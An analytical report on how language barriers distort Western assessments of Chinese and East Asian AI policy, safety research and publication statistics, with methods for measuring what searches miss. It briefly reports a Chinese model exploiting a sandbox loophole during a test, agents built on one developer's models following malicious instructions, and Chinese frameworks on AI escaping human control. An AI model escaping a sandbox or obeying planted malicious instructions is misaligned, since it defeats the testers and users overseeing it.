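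*Qiushi*'s choice of words therefore suggests "burst", but the context supports "explosion", because it mentions goals that diverge from human ones and a threat to survival, which belong to the same body of ideas as self-improving AI. The warning is serious in either translation. But only "explosion" implies that the journal accepts a particular theory of how the danger would arise, and a foreign analyst might draw significant conclusions from that.

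Readers also disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs writes that others may see it as the journal's own view, and points out that the article does not call for slowing down.

The timing of the *Qiushi* article is only weak evidence that it was a signal to Washington. It appeared a few days before Xi met President Trump on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, so something in it will precede almost any summit by a few days. The article also continued a line China had already taken. In July Xi had spoken publicly about losing control of AI, for the first time as far as Arcesati knows, and Rao reported that in September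 China combined warnings about AI with a refusal to slow down.

The safest conclusion is that extinction from AI is now a respectable subject in the Party's main theory journal. Evidence of a change in policy would have to come from rules, budgets or compulsory tests.

### Who is speaking

Even an accurate translation can mislead readers about whose words they are reading. News reports often describe an article as coming from "the Party's theory journal", but *Qiushi* and its website publish texts of very different standing.

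Xi's speeches rank highest. Below them are articles that officials sign with their names and posts, such as Yu Xiaohui's *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), on the frontier of AI and the competition over it. Yu is CAICT's president, so the article is good evidence of what the head of a state think tank will say in public. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint survey of China's AI industry by *Qiushi*'s economics editors and the think tank CCID. Such a survey may inform policy, but it is not a policy announcement.

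Pen names can mislead English readers. In mid-July, just before Xi's speech, *Qiushi* ran a commentary under the name Wen Ping. *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) argues that technology must always remain a human tool. Sinocism's translation labels "Wen Ping" as a pen name. Chinese publications often use pen names for collective or institutional views, but an English reader who saw only the name would assume the commentary was one person's opinion.

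Other texts on the website had not appeared in the journal. Zhong wrote his article on the OpenAI incident for the site. Yang's essay comes from *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister magazine whose editors had invited three scholars to write and offered the results "for readers' reference". Yang rejects the idea of AI as a mysterious "digital life" with a mind of its own and calls it a new tool of production. The site has also published fears about AI's independent goals, so its articles can't all represent the Party's position.

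Republication further hides a text's origins. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) is a commentary from an account connected with China's state broadcaster. A business newspaper republished it and Sina Finance carried that version, so a reader there could easily mistake it for financial journalism.

Good translators supply context about their sources. The English version of Di (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, lists the posts held by Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, and says that Di often exchanges views with officials at several ministries. This background shows that officials may hear Di's ideas, but not that they agree with them. In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding adds a note on the source of each candidate article. In one note, Ding admits to having followed the source's account since 2021 without reading it closely.

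### What machine translation changes

Language models have greatly reduced the work of reading foreign-language sources. CSET used one to translate the thousands of PLA requests in its procurement study, far more than a small team could have translated by hand. Sinocism labels several of its 2026 translations of articles from *Qiushi* and other outlets "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism". The Yuyuan Tantian commentary appears in English beside the Chinese, with a note explaining a play on a line from the philosopher Mencius.

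The label does not show how much the editors had to correct. A November briefing on AI translation by CNTI (2025), a research centre on news and technology, describes machine translation as steadily improving. This assessment covers the field as a whole and does not measure how well Chinese engineering papers or Korean decrees are translated. CNTI is particularly concerned about languages with little training text, a group that does not include Chinese, Japanese or Korean. But it warns that people have put unchecked AI translations on sites such as Wikipedia, where the translations spread false information and can end up in the training data of later models.

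A high average score would not make a translation safe to rely on. Suppose a model translates 99% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that a paper of 300 sentences contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Most translation errors would do no harm. The dangerous ones change a number, a negation or a term such as *anquan*, and a mistranslated term will probably recur throughout the document.

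Fluent English makes these errors harder to notice. The post *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism*, from the news-monitoring GDELT Project, contrasts current tools with the translators at FBIS and its British counterpart, BBC Monitoring, who revised their drafts repeatedly and put accuracy before style. In diplomatic texts, the meaning of a statement may depend on the difference between "no" and "never". GDELT says newer systems blur such distinctions and can translate the same text differently each time, turning "grain" into "gas" and then "weapons". The post gives no test figures and is undated, so the worst of these faults may have been fixed. The bias toward fluent English is harder to remove because most customers want fluency. If a model translates *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion", the sentence reads naturally and the reader cannot tell from it that other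 translations were possible.

Finding the right document remains difficult. Ding did not know that CAICT's tests of coding models existed, so a better translator would not have helped. Software can search more widely than one person, and ETO already combines automated and manual work to summarise and tag the articles in Scout. But people still decide which outlets Scout covers, and no model can search a site that blocks it or a database whose licence forbids bulk downloads.

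Judging authority is also hard to automate because the clues are often outside the text. The byline on Zhong's article credits *Qiushi*'s website, and the one on Yang's essay credits *Red Flag Manuscripts*. But the hidden metadata on both pages lists the source as the website of Xinhua, China's state news agency. A program that relied on that metadata would attribute both pieces to Xinhua, however well it translated them.

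## Effects on international assessments of AI risk

Finding and translating a document affects an assessment only if the people writing the assessment use the document. Their names and the sources they cite give some idea of what the assessment is based on, but don't show what the writers read and left out.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the *International AI Safety Report* to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Japan and South Korea, nominated members of its advisory panel. The named contributors include Zeng Yi, whom the *People's Daily* interviewed about superintelligence. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University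 are senior advisers.

The writing team is less international. Of its 33 members, not counting the chair, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI lists an affiliation in East Asia. Nearly all the others list institutions in Europe or North America. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A Chinese or Korean panel member could point out a missing source, but writers who couldn't read it would have to rely on a translation or on that person's account. Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including South Korea's LG AI Research and Naver but no Chinese developer.

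Of the first 92 references, about 6% of the list, 91 appear to be in English, judging by their titles or, for online pages, their web addresses. The exception is a Chinese page from ByteDance about its model Doubao 1.5-pro. The references are listed in the order the text cites them, so these 92 all come from the opening chapter, which covers what general-purpose AI is and how developers build it.

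Bengio and colleagues mark 41 of the 92 references as industry-affiliated. Eight of those come from Chinese companies: two each from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one each from ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. One comes from South Korea's LG and one from Japan's Sakana AI, and most of the rest are American. The other 51 references mostly name authors without their institutions, so the list alone does not show which countries they come from.

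This sample is not random. A chapter that introduces leading models is likely to cite Chinese developers but unlikely to cite Chinese standards, regulations or safety tests. The chapters on risk management would be a better place to look for those. Nobody appears to have published a count of the whole list by language, and even a full count would measure only what the writers cited. A writer who learned about a Chinese standard from Concordia AI's newsletter might cite the newsletter, which is in English.

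English sources may be enough for much of what the report covers. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable models and drops several subjects the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. Seven of the eight references from Chinese companies are technical papers the companies wrote in English.

Risk management is harder to judge from English sources. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Chinese companies have also described how they carry out the CAICT and AIIA safety commitments, but someone would have to read those descriptions to decide whether any count as frontier safety frameworks.

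### A think-tank report on Chinese AI

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), published by the think tank CNAS in June 2026, examines how advanced Chinese AI threatens American national security, through both the Chinese state's own use of it and the spread of Chinese models abroad. The report assesses systems from seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Remler also consulted dozens of experts through interviews and a roundtable.

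Chinese official documents are central to Remler's argument. To explain why the Communist Party wants AI, Remler names at least ten Chinese laws, plans and directives, nearly all from central authorities. They include the 2017 National Intelligence Law, the 2023 rules on generative AI and the latest five-year plan. Translators choose prominent texts like these first. Remler also cites Chinese military commentators who worried in 2023 that Western models could spread Western political values.

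Remler concludes that China's rules for AI are an instrument of political control and "not about safety in the Western sense". The evidence includes TC260's 2025 governance framework, which lists "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety" among its safety risks. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the second item would look ordinary if the translator had written "supply chain security".

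The evidence for political control is strong, but a regulator that censors chatbots can also try to prevent accidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), TC260's 2024 and 2025 frameworks dealt with AI escaping human control. CNCERT's warnings about OpenClaw and CAICT's tests of coding models concern dangers that Western safety engineers would recognise.

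Other findings in *Red Lines* don't depend on how anyone interprets Chinese policy or what the Chinese government means by safety. For example, Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models, a result that testers can check.

### From a database gap to a policy claim

Hung's study of AI publications shows how missing records can affect policy advice. It uses OpenAlex data distributed by the OECD's AI observatory and divides the credit for each paper among the countries where its authors work. These are the resulting shares of the world's AI publications:

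| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 18.3% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |

China's share appears to drop by two-fifths between 2010 and 2015, when OpenAlex lost most of its supply of CNKI records. In Hung's statistical test, the trends for China, the European Union and India all changed course in 2012. Hung links the date to the breakthrough in deep learning and China's national investment in AI.

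The loss of CNKI records is a more likely explanation. National shares add up to 100%, so losing Chinese papers raises every other country's share, which could explain why the EU's and India's shares changed direction in the same year. CSET's figures for leading AI conferences also show China's share more than doubling between 2010 and 2019. But nobody appears to have recalculated Hung's figures without the CNKI records, so this explanation remains an inference.

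If China had kept its 2010 share in 2015, the United States would have had 13.4% of the papers that year instead of 15.6%, and the American share would have fallen since 2010 instead of rising.

A simple formula shows which of the results for 2025 are sensitive to missing papers. Let s be China's recorded share and k the number of Chinese papers missing for each one recorded. If no other country's papers are missing, China's true share is:

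s(1 + k) / (1 + sk)

If OpenAlex were missing one Chinese AI paper for every one it held (k = 1), China's true share would be about 53%, and the American share would fall to about 9%. China would still rank first, by a wider margin.

Hung's finding about quality is more fragile. China had about 48% of high-impact AI publications in 2025 but only about 38% of all AI publications in that part of the analysis, so Hung concludes that its output is disproportionately high-impact. Suppose that OpenAlex lacked one Chinese paper for every two it held, and that none of the missing papers was highly cited. China's share of all publications would then be:

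(0.38 × 1.5) / (1 + 0.38 × 0.5) ≈ 48%

The difference would disappear. Such a gap in coverage is plausible, since in late 2024 OpenAlex held only about a quarter of the articles in the Chinese core journals it covered. Missing papers are less likely to reverse China's lead in citations per paper. Hung reports an average of about 38 citations for China and 15 for the United States. Even if half of China's papers were missing and nobody had cited them, China's average would be 19, still above the US average.

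| Hung's conclusion | Could missing Chinese papers change it? |
|---|---|
| China publishes the most AI papers | No, they would increase its lead |
| The American share has fallen sharply since 2000 | No |
| India's share has risen sharply | No, though its current share would be smaller |
| The trends for China, the EU and India changed course in 2012 | Yes, the date matches the loss of CNKI records |
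| AI publishing has become more concentrated since 2013 | Partly, since the trend starts when China's share was artificially low |
| China's output is disproportionately high-impact | Yes |
| Past American shares help to predict China's | Yes, because the false fall distorts both series |

Hung measures concentration by adding up the squares of each country's share. The increase in China's contribution to that total depends heavily on the starting year. It is about 1,000 points from 2015 to 2025, but less than half that from 2010 to 2025.

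Hung argues from these results that the concentration of AI research in China upsets the geopolitical balance, and that Western governments should rethink their funding and collaboration policies. China still leads in numbers despite the gap in the data. But the apparent surge after a long dip, which makes the advice sound urgent, may partly reflect records missing from the dip. Hung acknowledges problems with subject labels, causal interpretation and late indexing, but not with language coverage.

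Other counts from OpenAlex differ for reasons unrelated to language. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely used annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts only English-language publications. It puts China's share for 2024 at 17.8% and the United States' at 7.3%, while Hung puts China's at 33.1% for the same year. Much of the difference arises because 39.3% of the papers in the report's count have no known country. Without those papers, the shares would be 29.2% and 12.0%. Chinese papers may also be over-represented among them, because OpenAlex often fails to link articles in Chinese journals to an institution.

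Stanford HAI is more explicit about a similar gap in its software data. China accounts for 11.0% of the more popular AI projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, but Stanford HAI warns that this figure probably understates China's share because many Chinese developers use domestic sites such as Gitee and GitCode.

Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* also uses OpenAlex but finds that China appears on about twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025, while Hung's figures imply three times as many. Poleg counts a joint paper once for each country instead of dividing the credit. Such choices have affected policy debates for years. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) compared several databases using only articles in English and found that the year in which China overtook the United States or the EU in highly cited AI papers shifted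 by one to three years depending on the database. Anyone who quotes a crossover year should therefore say how the analyst counted papers and which languages the data covers.

### Does China care about losing control of AI?

In autumn 2026, many Americans argued that their country should slow down AI development before it built a machine that escaped human control, but that it couldn't do so unless China did, and China wouldn't. Thompson (2026), who sets out this argument in *How China Thinks About AI*, consulted a dozen specialists after repeatedly hearing it from people who admitted that they were not experts on China.

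People often argue that China would not slow down AI development because it does not care about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Chinese sources contradict the claim that officials ignore this danger, but they partly support the view that China would not slow down.

The clearest evidence of official concern is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the preface, TC260 says that AI models have begun to learn and improve themselves at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance because the technology could develop faster than people can predict or control, or in unforeseen directions. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control, and an appendix explains how to manage the risks of AI agents.

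At about the same time, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in *China Cyberspace* magazine. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* says Chen called for a "comprehensive security barrier". *Qiushi* went further in November, warning about AI and human survival.

TC260's framework calls for equal attention to development and safety, but describes innovation and development as the top priority. It is not binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview for the Chinese news programme *News 1+1*, described it as a yardstick that regulators could use to judge companies.

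Some Chinese institutions and business leaders see little immediate danger, as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control over AGI suggests. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel it. Thorbecke also reports that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

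Confidence in the state may also make the danger seem less serious. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo describes how China might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Officials who trust such measures can take the danger seriously and still see little reason to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

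Specialists disagree about how Chinese leaders and companies think about AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans debating AI interpret every event as evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. He said China's leaders have not already concluded that it will, and mainly see AI as a way to improve many industries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe, and that they expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security instead of solving all the problems themselves.

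Sheehan's and Chorzempa's views are compatible, because Sheehan is describing political leaders and Chorzempa is describing companies. Both differ from Remler's view that Chinese AI governance serves mainly to protect the Party. Chorzempa's account is the most worrying for safety, since companies that count on others to solve alignment may do little about it themselves.

A government could fear losing control of AI and still race because it distrusts its rival, and Sheehan thinks this kind of trap is real. The argument against slowing down can therefore hold even if China is concerned about the risks. Evidence of concern makes talks more promising, but it does not prove that China would slow down. It would be more useful to know whether China would accept limits that also bound the United States and that both countries could verify, which neither TC260's framework nor CAICT's ranking shows.

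Language explains only part of the confusion. TC260 published Framework 3.0 in Chinese and English in the same file, and Thorbecke thinks the English was clearly aimed at Western readers. Anyone who still claimed after September that China ignored loss of control had overlooked a document available in English. But CAICT's ranking and TC260's study of agents, which were originally in Chinese, are better evidence of how much priority Chinese institutions give the problem domestically.

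Short notices can also mislead Chinese readers. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the framework on the day of its release and described its general approach, but did not mention the warning about self-improving AI.

### The case that the gap matters little

Sceptics can accept all these examples and still doubt that foreign-language sources deserve much more attention. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so foreigners can download and test them. Chinese researchers publish most of their important frontier papers in English. The most sensitive work may never be published, so reading more Chinese journals would not reveal it.

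Testing is usually the best way to judge what a model can do. Stanford HAI reported in *Inside the AI Index* (2026) that Anthropic's top model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competitors in March 2026. American and British institutes measured the cyber abilities of Chinese models directly. An analyst with a week to assess a new model would learn more by running it than by searching the Chinese academic database CNKI.

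Tests cover only the models that testers can obtain and have time to examine. According to Remler, the US Department of Commerce had published just three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all delayed. Testing a model also does not show how widely armies, factories or power companies use it. To learn that, analysts need tenders, engineering papers and industry reports, many of which are in Chinese.

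Tests can also reveal unsafe behaviour. The American company Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, during a cybersecurity test. Developers sometimes acknowledge such problems themselves. In a recent paper, DeepSeek researchers including the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

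Foreign readers who know only English can also learn about Chinese safety research from hundreds of papers. According to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*, selected conferences accepted 812 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States. In 2024 the United States had led by 788 to 322. The halving of the American figure in one year suggests that the method or the choice of papers may have changed, so the reversal may be exaggerated.

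Those papers contain less about safety practice, such as which tests a company runs before release, who can delay a launch and how a bank monitors its chatbot. CAICT's reports, TC260's technical studies and company white papers cover more of this. An analyst who reads only English could mistake a lack of English documents for a lack of precautions. Reading the Chinese documents could also lower the analyst's opinion of the companies' safety practice, since Concordia AI found their disclosures generic.

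Papers in English can also go unnoticed if they use unfamiliar terms. According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe it differently. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge through robots and feedback from the physical world, while many Americans expect rapid improvement in software alone. A search for "recursive self-improvement" could therefore miss relevant Chinese work even if all of it were in English.

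The sceptics' case is weakest on government intent. Running a model cannot reveal whether officials plan to license it, require safety tests or use it in the army, and conference papers seldom discuss such plans. To judge intent, analysts have to compare speeches with drafts, final rules, standards and spending, but English readers mostly get the speeches. Analysts who rely only on speeches can overestimate China's commitment to preventing catastrophe, while those who see only examples of censorship could mistake its safety work for a pretence.

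Unpublished work may well be the larger unknown, but nobody has measured it. A recent leak undercut several AI experts who had insisted for years that China was not seriously pursuing AGI. Thompson reports that a transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 revealed that Liang was devoted to building it.

Secrecy is a reason to be cautious about any conclusion, including those based on English sources, but public documents are still useful because they often show where to look for secret ones. In Chinese-language documents, missing serial numbers revealed that Chinese authorities were withholding policies, and military tenders described systems that the PLA wanted but did not yet have.

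## How to measure and narrow the gap

Librarians, ecologists and medical researchers have developed ways to estimate what a search misses. Most of these methods would work for AI documents, though none finds everything.

| Method | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a database against a local list | Access to the list, and matching the records | Anything the list omits |
| Comparing two searches | A second, independent search | Documents that neither search could find |
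| Searching in the original language | Native readers who know the subject | Documents with unexpected wording or no online copy |
| Screening abstracts with a language model | At most a few dollars per 1,000 abstracts, plus human checks | Records without abstracts, and relevant ones the model rejects |
| Stating the limits on access | A paragraph of text | Everything the authors missed, since a statement recovers nothing |
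| Archiving sources | Storage and staff time | Documents that disappeared before anyone saved them |

### Checking a database against a local list

The most direct way to measure the gap is to check how much of a nearly complete local list appears in a foreign database, as Zhang and colleagues did with China's core journals. If the list is long, a random sample of 400 items is enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

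A list can also show at which stage documents get lost. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* examined 2,014 clinical trials that reviewers had already judged relevant. MEDLINE, a large medical database, held 1,456 of them (72%), and the best search strategy found 1,422 of those (98%). The search therefore found only 71% of the full list, which a test limited to trials in MEDLINE would not have revealed. A second database might have added many of the 558 trials that MEDLINE lacked, while better search terms could have added at most 34.

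Nobody has a complete list of Chinese AI safety documents. Analysts can instead check their coverage against smaller lists, such as a standards committee's catalogue or a journal's tables of contents, but each list includes only one publisher's documents.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Two incomplete lists can be used to estimate the total when no complete list exists. Ecologists invented this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked.

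Suppose one search finds 200 documents, a second finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The second search found 60 of the first list's 200 documents, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all relevant documents, its 150 documents are 30% of the total. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, the total N is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The searches found 290 different documents between them (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 remain unseen. The first search covered 40% of the total and the second 30%.

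Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version that adjusts for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the two lists above it gives 497. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 420 to 580.

The estimate can be much further off if the searches are not independent. In these invented cases, the true total is 500 documents, and the searches again find 200 and 150.

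| How the searches relate | On both lists | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 500 | 210 | 210 |
| They avoid each other's documents | 20 | 1,500 | 1,170 | 170 |
| They favour the same documents | 100 | 300 | 50 | 250 |

Searches in different languages tend to find different documents. An English search finds papers with English abstracts, while a search of Chinese websites finds many documents with no English at all. The small overlap makes the estimate of the total too high. Two searches that both start from well-known newsletters or highly cited papers overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. An underestimate is more dangerous because readers may conclude that little is missing.

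A safer comparison uses two searches in the same language that find documents in different ways. One analyst could search CNKI by keyword while another reads the contents pages of a sample of Chinese journals. Separate estimates for journals, theses and official documents would also help, since some kinds are easier to find than others. Even then, the estimated total includes only documents that both searches had some chance of finding, so it leaves out secret plans and pages that block foreigners.

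The estimate will also be too high if the analyst fails to recognise that the same document is on both lists. Missing 10 of the 60 matches above would raise the estimated total from 500 to 600. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* used approximate matching of titles, authors, dates and journals because small typing differences often prevent exact matches. Chinese papers need more care because the same title may appear in Chinese characters on one list and in English on the other.

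With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but the estimate varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues estimated the number of papers missing from two medical reviews. Two models gave 82 and 127 missing papers for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. An analyst of AI documents should therefore publish a range of estimates.

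### Searching in the original language

Translating English search terms is a poor way to search in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, because authors use several words for the same idea.

| English term | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 人工智能; 人工智慧 in Taiwan | 人工知能, AI | 인공지능, AI |
| Large language model | 大模型, 大语言模型, 大型语言模型 | 大規模言語モデル, LLM | 거대언어모델, 대규모 언어 모델 |
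| AI agent | 智能体, 智能代理 | AIエージェント | AI 에이전트 |
| Hallucination | 幻觉 | ハルシネーション, 幻覚 | 환각, 할루시네이션 |

Korean authors also differ on where to put spaces, and a search for one spacing may miss the other.

Native readers who know the subject can build a better list of search terms by adding terms from relevant documents, as CSET did for its Chinese AI terms, until further terms turn up almost nothing new. They need to update the list as new terms come into use. Broad words such as *anquan* (safety or security) work only when combined with a term for AI.

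The searchers should then test the list on relevant documents they did not use to build it. If it finds 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90%. True recall is probably lower, because the documents people already know about are usually prominent and conventionally worded. A good test set would include unusually worded documents, such as the Ministry of State Security's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".

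Screening every paper in selected journals avoids the need for search terms. *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021) used this method in 16 languages to find studies that tested ways of protecting wildlife and habitats. The team recruited 38 native speakers with training in relevant subjects and gave them written criteria with worked examples. Each practised on 51 English papers, of which 14 met the criteria. The searchers then scanned the title and abstract of every paper in their journals and read the promising ones in full. Experienced assessors checked the results, mostly from English summaries.

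The searchers looked at 419,679 papers and kept 1,234 relevant studies. The work took more than two years. Amano and colleagues identified 465 journals but had enough people and time to cover only 326, and they dropped Swedish and Dutch because they found no willing native speakers. They also left out theses and reports, which would be a serious omission in a search for Chinese AI safety work.

Following the references in English papers takes less work but finds little non-English research. Hannah, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Language barriers in conservation science citation networks*, checked who had cited 329 of the non-English studies that Amano and colleagues collected. The median study had no citations from English papers, compared with 37 for a sample of English studies. Many had plenty of citations in their own language, so a searcher would do better to follow references from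 one Chinese paper to another.

Searching Chinese text can also find AI companies that database labels miss. For *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021), CSET and the company Amplyfi used software to search 235,000 Chinese web documents for companies that appeared to work on AI. Of 888 such companies, 97% were in at least one of two business databases, but only 21% had an AI label or description there. The share was about the same in the Chinese database (16%) as in the English one (15%), so language was not the main cause of the missing labels. Arnold and colleagues checked 40 of the unlabelled companies and found that 28 did work on AI.

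### Screening abstracts with a language model

A search broad enough to catch unusual documents returns far more than people can read. Human screening is slow and expensive. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) cites one review in which two people checked each of 14,923 abstracts, which took 189 days in total, and an estimate that a full review can cost up to $141,194.

Language models can do the first round of screening cheaply. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to screen 16,645 records from five medical reviews for about $23. Prompted to include anything doubtful, it missed four of 259 relevant papers and rejected about 63% of the records, leaving roughly 6,000 for people to check. Precision was only 2% to 15% because relevant papers were rare. AI safety papers are probably rare in Chinese journals too, so analysts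 should expect many false positives.

Kataoka and colleagues also compared ten models on 1,993 records about animal studies of depression. These are six of them, each at its best setting for recall:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.1% | 53.4% | $1.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.9% | 47.9% | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.9% | 49.1% | $1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.1% | 68.0% | $0.38 |
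| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.9% | 72.2% | $0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.0% | 73.7% | $0.93 |

Newer models tended to reject more papers, despite instructions not to. Accepting records that Gemini 3.8 Flash rated as having at least a 5% chance of being relevant raised its recall to 97.5%, but also let in more irrelevant ones. Anyone who switches to a newer model should therefore test it again.

A screening method can have high recall on a small test and still miss many relevant records in the full collection. For *SciLitBench* (2026), Zabaleta and Lin collected 42,981 records, labelled 2,000 by hand, and found 52 relevant. They chose a combination of models that missed none of the relevant records in their test, then used it on the other 40,981. The models rejected 36,816 records, which cut human reading by about 90%. Zabaleta and Lin checked a random 500 of the rejected records and found two that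 were relevant.

Two missed papers in a sample of 500 rejected records imply about 147 among all the rejected records. The models and the human check that followed had found 1,767 papers, so recall was probably about 92%. That estimate rests on only two papers, so recall could be from about 77% to 99%. Every project that uses a model to reject documents should check a sample of the rejects in this way, separately for each language.

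There is less evidence on languages other than English. In *Closing the Language Gap in HEOR Reviews*, presented in November 2026, von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, Li and colleagues tested a screening tool on 3,053 Chinese records from CNKI and Wanfang about the cost of cancer care. The tool picked out 109 for people to check, and about a third of those were suitable. The results include no recall figure, so readers can't tell how many suitable papers the tool rejected. One team member works for the company that makes the tool.

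Berdejo-Espinola, Ye and Amano (2025) trained a classifier on Spanish conservation papers. In a test, the classifier found all nine relevant papers and removed 70% of the irrelevant ones. But nine papers is a small sample, and a classifier that finds only 72% of relevant papers would still find all nine about one time in twenty. Of the 111 relevant Spanish papers the earlier conservation study found, 42 had no abstract, so a tool that reads abstracts could not have screened them properly.

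A score cut-off that works in English may fail in another language. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) trained a model on English news articles about economic policy and used it on articles in other languages. The model's scores shifted between languages, so each language needed its own cut-off.

Published error rates may also be too optimistic. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 440 tests of models on review tasks. For 99.8% of these tests, the researchers who ran them did not report setting the test data aside before adjusting the model's instructions, so they may have tuned the instructions on the same papers they used to measure performance.

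Even so, screening is now cheap enough to test one of the largest gaps in the AI counts. ETO's corpus has about 80 million papers with titles only in languages other than English. A model could screen them all untranslated for about $110,000 at the average price in the five medical reviews, or for less than $6,000 at the price of the cheapest model in the table. Screening a random sample of 100,000 would cost about $140 and give a first estimate of how many safety papers the English-text condition excludes. These figures are rough because the prices come mostly from English abstracts. People would still have to check the model's results, and the model cannot screen the CNKI records that the corpus no longer receives.

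Models are much worse at extracting evidence from full papers. In Zabaleta and Lin's tests, the strongest models found only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that people had noted. A model can help an analyst decide which Chinese papers to read, but its summary may leave out the caveats.

### When other languages changed the conclusions

In conservation research, the non-English studies that Amano and colleagues found increased the area of the world with any evidence by 25%. They also increased the number of species with evidence by 32% for birds, 9% for mammals and 5% for amphibians. Critics of non-English research were partly right about quality, since studies in 10 of the 16 languages tended to have weaker designs than English ones.

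Excluding studies in other languages can also change a numerical result. In *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses*, Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) looked for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, with enough data in both English and Japanese, and found four. Leaving out the Japanese-language studies considerably changed the average effect in two of them, and even its direction. Four is a small sample, and in one of the meta-analyses 25 of the 31 studies were in Japanese, which would be unusual in most fields.

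The best evidence for the sceptics comes from medicine. *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 70 reports by the German agency that assesses medical treatments. Thirty-eight of them included non-English papers, 126 in all, and removing those papers changed the conclusions of only four reports. The study also cites a review by Dobrescu and colleagues, in which leaving out papers in other languages changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%). The German agency has searched only for papers in English and German since September 2018.

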